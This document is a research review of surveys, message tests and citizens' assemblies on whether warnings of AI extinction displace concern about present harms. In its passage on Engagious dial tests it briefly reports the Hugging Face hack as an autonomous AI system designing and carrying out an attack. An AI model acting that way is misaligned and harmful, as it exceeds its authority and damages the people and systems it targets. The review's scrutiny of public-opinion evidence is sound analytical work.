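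The distraction hypothesis predicts that warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms by more than chance would explain, and that the reduction appears again when the experiment is repeated. An effect near zero counts against the hypothesis, provided the study was large enough to detect a drop that matters.

A rise in concern about catastrophe would not by itself confirm that warnings displace concern about present harms. Suppose Marta, the invented accountant, rates job loss at 8 out of 10 and extinction at 4, then reads an alarming article and raises extinction to 6. Her concern about job loss has not changed. If she had also lowered job loss to 6, the critics would be right about her. If she had kept job loss at 8 but raised extinction to 9, they could claim to be partly right, because she would be as concerned about job loss as before but would now rank it below extinction.

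Survey experiments cannot test the part of the displacement argument that concerns money and politics. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into causal steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention away from present harms. The paper doubts the first step and suggests that ChatGPT's release is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted the investment and made people worry about where AI was heading.

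### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test of the effect on individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, all from Prolific, a panel of paid volunteers. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

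The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and their opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five items about existential risks, another five about immediate risks, and a third five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, a measure the researchers call capability. The researchers later decided that this measure combined two questions, so participants in Study 2 rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

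The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. A positive number means that people who read them gave higher ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
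| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

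The adjusted P values in the last column matter most because they correct for the number of tests. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. For immediate harms, six of the seven estimated effects are positive, but only the one from Study 1 remains statistically significant after the adjustment.

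The exception is the strongest evidence for distraction in the paper. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the adjusted P value just missed the significance threshold. This effect is plausible, since losing a job may look less significant to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But Study 3 repeated the question with a larger sample and found no fall. Its effect and P value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so it could have missed a small drop but probably not one as large as Study 2's. Half of the Study 2 sample was British, so a difference between the countries remains possible.

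Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, and their figures support this. But they also write that respondents are "much more concerned" with immediate than with existential risks, and a picture caption in the University of Zurich's press release for the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reads "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". Both claims go further than the study's questions allow. Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and AI as less capable of causing them, but gave the two about the same score for impact. They were not asked how worried they were, and someone who thinks extinction unlikely may still dread it.

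Supporters of the extinction warnings have also read too much into the study. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took the results to mean that news of existential risks clearly increases concern about immediate harms. That is plausible, because a new reason to fear something rarely makes the old reasons less frightening. But only one of the seven estimates survived the adjustment, so the claim remains a guess, though a reasonable one.

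### What five headlines cannot show

The participants read a few short items once and answered questions in the same survey. This design would miss any displacement that takes months of repetition, with one story crowding another off the front page. The comparison group was also already familiar with the subject, because the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British AI summit had all been in the news by February 2024. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines after a year of coverage.

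Ratings also don't measure which concerns people would put ahead of others. Hoes and Gilardi had people rank outcomes in the earlier studies, but in the article they test the distraction hypothesis only on the ratings.

The article also does not report effect sizes for the reverse effect, where present harms weaken concern about extinction. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that this might happen even if warnings of extinction do not weaken concern about present harms. The experiments included a group that read only about immediate risks, so the data to check this exist.

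*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, weighs the Zurich result against the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can cause documented harms to be overlooked. It accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but argues that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature has a limited number of hearing days, and a day spent on superintelligence cannot also be spent on automated benefit decisions, whatever voters think of either issue.

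Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote one of the 2023 critiques of the extinction statement, thinks the institutional version of the distraction argument has failed as well. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he admitted that he had been wrong about distraction and said he had changed his mind more than a year before the Zurich paper. He distinguished individual opinion from the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he wrote, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other despite being unwilling to work together. Mowshowitz, by contrast, believes the association with AI ethics made the word "safety" toxic in Trump's Washington and so harmed the case for preventing extinction.

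Both men reported impressions of politics, which are weaker evidence than an experiment. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that the warnings have probably not drawn resources from present harms. A proper test would track grants, hearings and enforcement staff over several years and compare them with what would have happened without the warnings, which nobody can observe.

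### Persuasion, mobilisation and deliberation

Persuasion changes what people believe, and researchers can measure it by comparing people's ratings with a control group's. Mobilisation gets people to act, for example by signing a petition, calling a representative, marching or changing their vote, and the natural measure is a count of those acts. Deliberation aims at neither, so unlike a campaign, a deliberative forum can succeed whichever way opinion moves, or if opinion doesn't change.

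A message can do one of these things without the others. Marta might believe that AI could end humanity but do nothing about it because she cannot see what an accountant could do. She might learn nothing new from a leaflet about automated bookkeeping but still go to a meeting because of it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talking about extinction is a poor way to build a movement, though they take the danger seriously. They wrote it for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risk. They recommend starting with concerns about jobs and children, then steering the resulting pressure towards rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety testing before release.

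Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the weakness of extinction messages. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers concede that they inferred this from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. One of their own examples, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, fits the theory poorly because it moved the public despite confronting viewers with mass death in a nuclear war. They reply that its audience knew the images of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the Second World War. If so, the lack of a reference point matters more than the fear of dying, and a vivid real incident might make AI catastrophe easier to take seriously.

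Trippenbach and colleagues also compare Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news that a Californian teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot produced a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide". The timing fits their argument. But people search for names and events in the news, and few would type "AI extinction" even if the idea worried them a lot. The researchers call search data "illustrative but limited".

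The new evidence in the paper is a message test. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans took part in an online exercise about which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Pollsters call the method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, and in its simplest form the score is

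score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each message would appear about three times per respondent, or some 3,500 times in all. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, with little variation between the three versions. Messages about weapons scored moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

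A MaxDiff score is relative, like a wiki survey's, so existential risk could come last whether all of the respondents or none of them were ready to march against it. The exercise recorded what people said would move them, and no one checked whether they acted. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, a measure closer to action, but their article does not include those results.

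Some details in the paper weaken its headline claim. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranks worst or second-worst for most groups, and fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds. Without one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist, the mental health theme's average would have been zero rather than negative. With only three messages per theme, a single badly written one can lower the average for existential risk in the same way. The paper recommends jobs as a theme for mobilising the public, but people in the focus groups, though they cared deeply about jobs, rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

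The moderate score for weapons also complicates the contrast between catastrophic and concrete risks. Weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk, and messages about them appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, who were evidently willing to hear about mass death from a cause they could picture.

Small turnouts at protests give the Seismic argument some support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Their signs included "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", whereas an AI-generated picture of the event showed them with a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS".

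Newer polling gives less support to the claim that warnings about survival leave the public unmoved. After an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026, the American data analyst David Shor reported that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job loss within ten years. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Within a few months, voters had heard about the resignation, a hacking incident and forecasts of unemployment, so Shor's figures cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

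### Dial tests before and after the Hugging Face story

In a dial test, people listening to a message turn a dial to show their reactions moment by moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups that the firm ran on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate categories. The summary gives no group sizes, dial scores or sponsor. Focus groups are usually small, so the findings are best read as a professional's account of what seemed to work.

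According to Engagious, the message that worked best began with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then covered the Hugging Face incident, and only after that the catastrophic risks of humans using AI to cause mass harm or gain control over others, and of AI becoming a threat by itself. It ended with proposals for regulation.

The first version of the script supported the catastrophic part with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack, which most participants had not heard and which horrified many of them. Its researchers report a "sizable persuasive effect" and say that future dangers no longer sounded like scaremongering. Platformer's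 *A big week for AI denialism* describes the hack as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. The story gave listeners the concrete reference point that the Seismic researchers had found missing.

The improvement may have other causes. Between rounds the researchers also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, because users did not feel any dumber, and replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. They also added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, after which participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. Because several things changed at once and the scores are unpublished, nobody outside the firm can tell how much the Hugging Face story contributed.

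The effect of the message's order is also unproven. Engagious expected beforehand that the message should start with today's problems, win credibility and then introduce catastrophe. The summary mentions no version that opened with catastrophe, so the sequence may matter less than the content. *UK Compass*, a British study that dial-tested five AI policy messages, gives another reason for caution. Messages that offered hope without naming anyone responsible did well while people were listening but collapsed when they thought about them afterwards.

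Engagious reported that participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips. A pause was not among them, so the groups' support does not show whether they would have stopped development.

The groups hesitated for different reasons. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would not bind itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials would enforce them competently. Engagious also tested a script arguing the techno-optimist case,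 and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. The firm had just written and revised the case for safety, and does not say in its summary whether it took the same care with the techno-optimist script.

### An evening at Harvard

Harvard University hosted a public talk on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Attendees filled in an anonymous survey before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) analysed the answers of the 89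 people whose two surveys they could match.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. Agreement with the exact wording of the 2023 statement, that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, rose from 93% to 96%.

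Both changes are smaller than they look. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the smallest possible rise in the median from 50% was 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. On global priority, the rise from 93% to 96% is a net gain of two people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%, or about 11 people.

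The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke, because people who go to an evening talk about a book with that title mostly find the subject alarming already. In 2023, AI researchers who answered a similar question gave a median of 5%, though they weren't told to assume that companies proceed unimpeded. In a national poll that year, 70% of voters agreed with the statement on global priority, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The matched sample also leaves out about half of the roughly 180 attendees, which would include anyone who left early in annoyance.

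The study also had no control group. Outside news can hardly explain a change over a single hour, but politeness might, since people who have just heard an author argue that everyone will die may feel some pressure to raise their number, even anonymously. Soares was the speaker and wrote the study with Kestin, who moderated the conversation. They describe most of these limitations in the paper, but researchers with no part in the event would have been better placed to design the questions and interpret the answers.

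People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, for example that language models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier systems would have. However, only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support any explanation.

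The evening had some features of deliberation, because Kestin had collected objections from colleagues beforehand and put them to Soares. But Soares, who had written a book for one side, was the only expert newcomers heard, and he answered every objection himself. They also had no small groups in which to discuss the arguments. The survey had no questions about jobs, bias or misinformation, so it cannot show whether concern about those harms fell as estimates of extinction risk rose.

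## Citizens' assemblies and juries

Members of a citizens' assembly or jury usually have several days and a range of witnesses, whereas the Harvard audience spent an hour with one expert. In the cases below, members often insisted that humans keep control of AI, but none of the organisers reports a call for a pause.

The most informative case is an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Its organisers first surveyed 734 people from the mailing list its members came from, asking about uncontrollable AI alongside more familiar harms. Readers can therefore compare what people said individually with what 40 of them wrote after four days together.

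### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

The AI centre at EPFL, a federal university in Lausanne, ran a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva and published the results in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. EPFL wrote to all of them, inviting people to fill in an online questionnaire and say whether they would spend two weekends on the assembly. About 10%, or 734 people, answered, and 177 of them offered to take part.

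The organisers then drew 40 members by weighted lottery. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group as close as possible to all the targets. When somebody declined, the organisers drew a replacement from the remaining volunteers in the same way.

Two-stage selection of this kind is common. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies on how organisations may use personal data, reports that organisers usually send about 10,000 to 30,000 invitations. Only volunteers enter the lottery, and in Switzerland about one in 40 of the people invited volunteered. If volunteers differ from everyone else, the members probably will too, which researchers call the volunteer effect. EPFL's published figures show part of it.

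| Group | People | University-level education | Political right (8–10 on a 0–10 scale) | Living in the canton of Vaud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| Volunteers | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% | 26.6% |
| Assembly members | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% | 22.5% |

Volunteers were better educated than the other respondents, less often on the right, and more often from Vaud, the canton where EPFL is based. Among respondents who gave their political position, the percentages imply that about 11 of the 74 on the right volunteered (15%), compared with about a quarter of the rest. With so few people, chance could just about explain the gap.

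The weighted lottery corrected some of this. Graduates made up a smaller share of members than of respondents, because the organisers were trying to match the population. But a lottery can correct only for characteristics that the organisers chose to balance. Most members had jobs and voted regularly, very few were unemployed, and most households had enough money or more than enough. There may have been few members for whom losing a job to AI would be a disaster.

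Nobody knows what the 6,266 people who did not reply think. EPFL suspects that short deadlines and a technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI, and 87% of those who did reply had already used an AI tool. Every volunteer had filled in the questionnaire, so EPFL could check whether volunteers were more frightened of AI, or more excited by it, than other respondents. Its published comparison covers only canton, education and politics.

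### Concern and priority before the assembly

The survey respondents were split on AI's effect on society, with 37% positive, 31% negative and 30% neutral, but 70% wanted public authorities to set strict rules for AI development.

EPFL then asked how concerned they were about six possible problems. The risk that AI systems become "too powerful or uncontrollable" ranked fourth, with 63% very or extremely concerned. It came below malicious use such as hacking (81%), deepfakes and disinformation (77%) and loss of privacy (65%), and above job losses (59%) and biased decisions (50%). The margin of error for a random sample of 734 is 3.6 points, so concern about privacy and uncontrollable AI was effectively level.

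Respondents could also pick up to two of six priorities for Switzerland's AI policy. EPFL reports the results as shares of all the choices made. Preventing "uncontrolled or dangerous AI" received 21.3% of the choices, but nearly twice that percentage of respondents picked it.

To convert a share of choices into a share of people, one has to know how many choices the average person made. EPFL gives the result for data protection in both forms, as 36.4% of choices and as 68% of respondents. The same ticks lie behind both numbers, and only the total they are divided by changes, so

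choices per respondent = 68 ÷ 36.4 ≈ 1.87

and

share of respondents who chose preventing dangerous AI = 21.3% × 1.87 ≈ 40%.

Most people used both of their choices, and about 290 of the 734 used one on dangerous AI. The table shows concern alongside priority. The last column applies the same conversion to every option, and a dash means EPFL did not include the item in that question.

| Subject | Very or extremely concerned | Share of priority choices | Share of respondents (estimate) |
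|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking | 81% | – | – |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | – | – |
| Privacy and personal data | 65% | 36.4% | 68% |
| Uncontrollable or dangerous AI | 63% | 21.3% | 40% |
| Job losses and support for workers | 59% | 9.1% | 17% |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | – | – |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | – | 21.8% | 41% |
| The economy | – | 6.2% | 12% |
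| Fair access to AI | – | 5.2% | 10% |

Swiss respondents' concern about job losses and uncontrollable AI differed by only four points, but more than twice as many made dangerous AI a priority as job losses. The Seismic Foundation's American message test found the reverse order, with jobs first and existential risk last. It used a different method, however, and asked which messages would move people to act. A Swiss respondent may think the state should guard against uncontrollable AI and still be more likely to sign a petition about layoffs.

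These results do not clearly support either side in the dispute over extinction warnings. Privacy, a present harm, was the top priority, but job loss, the harm that critics of the warnings mention most, came far below dangerous AI. The wording also makes the results uncertain. Respondents could not choose hacking or deepfakes as a policy priority, although these worried them most, and some may have ticked "dangerous AI" with criminals in mind.

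EPFL's own summary does not mention that the Swiss were asked about loss of control. It lists the percentages for malicious use, deepfakes, privacy and job losses, but leaves out the 63% who were very concerned about uncontrollable AI, a higher figure than the one for job losses. Its key message on priorities names data protection and ethical framing, but not the prevention of dangerous AI, which was half a point behind ethical framing.

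### What the Swiss members proposed

The assembly met on 1–2 and 15–16 November. Members spent the first day and part of the second learning about AI, and by the end of the first weekend they had sorted their expectations and worries into eight clusters of issues. On the third day they cut these to five, merging some and setting one aside as a separate theme. On the last day they wrote proposals for each issue, some addressed to society at large and some to policymakers, and edited the wording together. EPFL counts 20 proposals, though the English version numbers only 19.

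| Issue | Addressed to society | Addressed to policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the state | Politicians, experts and citizens together guide and assess AI strategy; more research at home and with other countries | A federal office for AI; lasting funds for AI research and development |
| Access and education | Support for media, schools and associations that inform the public; local events that favour human contact | Expert centres for training and risk prevention; more money for social, cultural and sports activities |
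| Work | Protective measures and updated training; money from umbrella organisations and unions for retraining | A tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; help with career changes |
| Traceability | A label for human creations; a right for authors to refuse AI use of their work | Federal recognition of the label; stronger copyright |
| Responsible practice | Courses on data protection, scams and the dangers of AI | Ethics legislation with an independent audit body; a federal task force on cybercrime |

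None of these proposals mentions loss of control, though a federal AI office or publicly funded research could take it up later. The independent audit body comes closest, since an auditor with legal powers could in principle test whether a system obeys its operators, but the members wanted it to check ethical compliance and good practice and to award a label. The cybercrime task force addresses the largest worry in the survey, but it would help against catastrophe only if the crimes it prevented included attacks on targets such as the power grid.

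The clearest statement about control is in the preamble, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". The members say they do not want AI to make decisions in their place, and they call for limits on the "autonomous decision-making capacity" of AI systems and for a relationship of control instead of dependence. Taken literally, such limits are close to what people worried about catastrophic AI risk ask for, because a system that cannot act without approval has fewer ways to escape control.

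The context suggests that the members had something more everyday in mind. In the same preamble they ask that everyone be free not to use AI, urge people to keep human friends, and worry about young people becoming dependent on it. A person who lets a chatbot choose her job has lost control in this sense, even if nobody else is in danger. The organisers assembled the preamble from spontaneous remarks at the end of the assembly, whereas the members drafted, debated and approved the proposals together on the last day. No proposal makes the limit on autonomy a law or has an authority enforce it. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a short summary on its website, nevertheless presents "meaningful human control" as one of the proposals' three main themes, along with privacy and transparency.

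The members thought AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and wanted politicians to act without delay, but they did not ask for a pause. Survey respondents also looked mainly to their own government, with 31% giving it primary responsibility for governing AI and 7% choosing international organisations. Members who wanted proposals that Swiss politicians could carry out had little reason to suggest a pause, since a Swiss federal office cannot stop a laboratory in California.

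The witnesses probably mattered too. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, introduced the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, and Swiss projects. Two members of the lower house of parliament discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. On the second day, members heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss organisation. EPFL's account of the hearings includes no session on catastrophic risk. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that elites cannot easily manipulate such assemblies through framing. That is some reassurance about the arguments members heard, but if no witness raised catastrophic risk, members were unlikely to weigh it.

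EPFL organised the assembly, helped pay for it, hosted it and supplied its main expert. The members also named it first as an example of an institution that should receive lasting research funds, and they rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey, so the members may have been repeating a view they arrived with.

### What a group of 40 can show

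The margin of error for 40 people, by the formula used for opinion polls, is 0.98/√40, or about 15 points either way. If 24 members support a proposal and 16 oppose it, support among people like them could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The vote would have to reach 27 to 13 to make it fairly certain that a majority outside the room agreed. A group of this size can also easily miss minority views altogether. If 7% of a region held some opinion, there would be about a one-in-20 chance that none of the 40 did.

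Even this margin of error understates the uncertainty in a vote taken at the end. The formula assumes that each person's answer is independent of the others', but by the fourth day the 40 members had heard the same experts and argued with one another. A second assembly, drawn from the same volunteers but with different witnesses, could have reached different conclusions, and no margin of error accounts for that.

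The formula can still help test whether loss of control is missing from the proposals because the lottery happened to pick people who didn't care about it. If 40% of the volunteers had put dangerous AI among their two priorities, as 40% of the respondents did, a draw of 40 members would include about 16 of them on average, and between 10 and 22 about 19 times in 20. Bad luck in the draw is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the volunteers may have been less worried than the respondents. EPFL could settle this by checking how the 40 members answered the survey.

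There are several other possible explanations. The survey gave people a list that included uncontrollable AI, while the assembly had no list to start from. Majority choices might also have removed a priority that 40% shared, but then job losses, which only 17% had prioritised, should have been removed too, and the members devoted a whole issue to them. Job loss is easier to write proposals about, because governments already have unemployment insurance and training budgets. The members may also have become less afraid. In an exit survey, 39 members reported on average a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant shift. However, there was no control group, and EPFL's summary of the exit survey does not separate fear of losing control from other attitudes.

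### The Belgian panel and international agreements

Belgium's federal government convened a 60-member citizens' panel in 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council. The panel met over three weekends, and its members set most of the agenda themselves. The Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), contains the members' text and the organisers' account of the process.

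The organisers sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies (7.2%). They worked harder than the Swiss to counter the volunteer effect. Half the letters went to people in poorer circumstances, who are much less inclined to join such panels. About a third of the places were for people under 26. Members received 320 euros, childcare and, if they lived far from Brussels, a hotel room. All 60 came to the first weekend and only three dropped out. Even so, 47% had some higher education, against a target of 41%, and only two had no more than primary schooling, although the target implied about four.

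The organisers asked members how they saw the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. They opened with demonstrations of 15 applications in fields such as health, defence and the media, rather than a lecture on the challenges of AI, which would have framed the discussion. Members then chose the themes, and guest speakers responded to the points members had raised.

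The agenda was open but leaned towards development. The first question assumed that AI would keep developing, and the demonstrations showed what it can do. The organisers also suggested that members discuss how AI might develop, instead of recommending what the EU should or should not do. A member who wanted a pause could have said so, but would have been going against the way the discussion was framed.

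The panel adopted nine key messages almost unanimously. They concern work, learning to live with AI, economic power, scientific research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in decisions involving AI. The members felt strongly about deepfakes and said the EU's AI Act wrongly treats them as low risk. According to a press release from Press Club Brussels, the Act still did not fully match the citizens' concerns, especially on deepfakes and the environment.

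The panel came closest to addressing catastrophic risk when it discussed global agreements. Members pointed out that countries had treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines but none on AI, and they wanted the EU to lead negotiations for some. They suggested copying the approach of the landmine treaty, which willing states joined first and others later. One member wrote a poem for the introduction that compared AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom.

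The agreements they proposed were more modest than the comparison with nuclear weapons implies. They would cover ethical rules, including rules for AI in armed conflict, the climate impact of AI, and social justice, but would not limit how powerful AI systems may become. The participants also worried that agreements might slow AI in Europe to the advantage of other powers, and called for a balance between promoting European values and keeping up a "rapid pace of development", which is close to the opposite of a pause. They did want the EU to have one fairly strong power, to force companies to withdraw AI systems from its market after misuse or a breach of the rules.

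Their views on human control were more detailed than the Swiss preamble's. They wanted people involved throughout a decision, not only at the end, and thought doctors should always have the last word on diagnosis and treatment. They were more permissive on defence, writing that humans must bear ultimate responsibility but that a machine may take a decision if people intervene in the input phase and control the data it uses. They thought AI might even improve some military decisions because it is insensitive to emotion. Someone worried about losing control of AI would find human control of the inputs a weak safeguard, because it doesn't guarantee that people can stop what the system does.

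The members also worried about power concentrated in a few companies, most of them outside Europe. They called such monopolies a danger to democracy if the companies' values clashed with European ones or if the companies blocked services or information. They proposed helping several European companies grow. This might spread power more widely, but it would also add competitors to the race, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated competitive dynamics as one of the two most severe risks. The members admitted that they had not fully developed their position on the subject and proposed a separate citizens' panel on it.

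Before and after the panel, members rated their agreement with statements about AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Agreement that AI's development "worries me" fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers call this a sign that citizens' panels transform people, but they had no control group and warn that the figures apply only to these members.

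Before the first session, members already agreed almost unanimously (4.9 out of 5) that AI has many useful applications and could bring the country economic opportunities. People who thought AI mostly harmful seem to have been rare on the panel, perhaps because few had volunteered.

Although their worry dropped, the members put work first among the nine messages and listed the risks of unemployment, lost pay and a later retirement age. They also raised the ideas of a "robot tax" and a universal basic income. Citing the 1.5 as evidence that informed citizens stop fearing for jobs would overlook what those citizens wrote. As with Marta, the invented accountant, worry and support for a policy did not change together.

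The Belgian members became less worried about AI after watching useful applications at work, while the Harvard audience raised its estimates of catastrophe after listening to an author who expects human extinction. These results don't contradict each other, because the Belgians were asked about AI in general and the Harvard audience about extinction. But both groups' opinions moved in the direction their briefing favoured, which is a reason to check the speakers and demonstrations before reading the conclusions.

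### Assemblies and juries on particular uses of AI

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, held the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 with the Center for New Democratic Processes. The organisers used "high risk" for AI systems that can do serious damage to individuals, rather than for catastrophic risk. According to Brookings, the Washington think tank that hosted the launch of the results that December, members deliberated on how to assess risk, who is accountable, and what harms might come from administrative, health, search and face recognition systems.

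*Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes 40 randomly selected adults from 21 states who met by videoconference over eight days. They ranged from college students to retirees and covered the political spectrum. Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists explained how AI systems work, how governments regulate them, and what happens when developers build them from browsing histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Public Opinion on AI* (2024) adds that the organisers paid members for their time, which lowers one barrier to volunteering.

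The members saw trade-offs in every field they discussed. They thought AI could improve medical diagnosis, but wanted accuracy and accountability because a wrong answer might harm patients or discriminate against marginalised groups. They thought face recognition might help public safety but also invade privacy and misidentify people by race or gender. They also agreed, without the organisers proposing it, that violating someone's human or civil rights is a serious harm even if the AI system is "technically correct".

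Members held individual users responsible for misusing AI, but a larger share wanted to hold developers and deploying organisations accountable for harm. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is to blame in a given case. Both principles could apply to a catastrophe as easily as to a wrongful arrest, though courts could assign blame only if they survived the catastrophe. Zhang mentions no proposal for a pause. Members were considering systems that organisations already use, so anyone who feared a future superintelligence would have had to change the subject to raise it.

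Zhang recommends that public research bodies pay for such assemblies to keep them independent of corporate interests. Her other evidence of success is that nearly all the members said at the end that they knew enough to explain to someone what AI is and what it does. This measures their confidence, and a test of what they had learned would be stronger evidence, particularly if it covered subjects on which the experts disagree.

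In Brussels, researchers asked a jury of about 20 residents how an AI system that does not yet exist should distribute electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough power for everyone. According to Pop Stefanija and Heyman's *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026), the jurors had to say which principles should guide the system and which red lines it must not cross. They used speculative fiction and AI-generated images to picture the situation, and produced a ranked list of households, a ranked list of values, and conditions for putting those values into practice.

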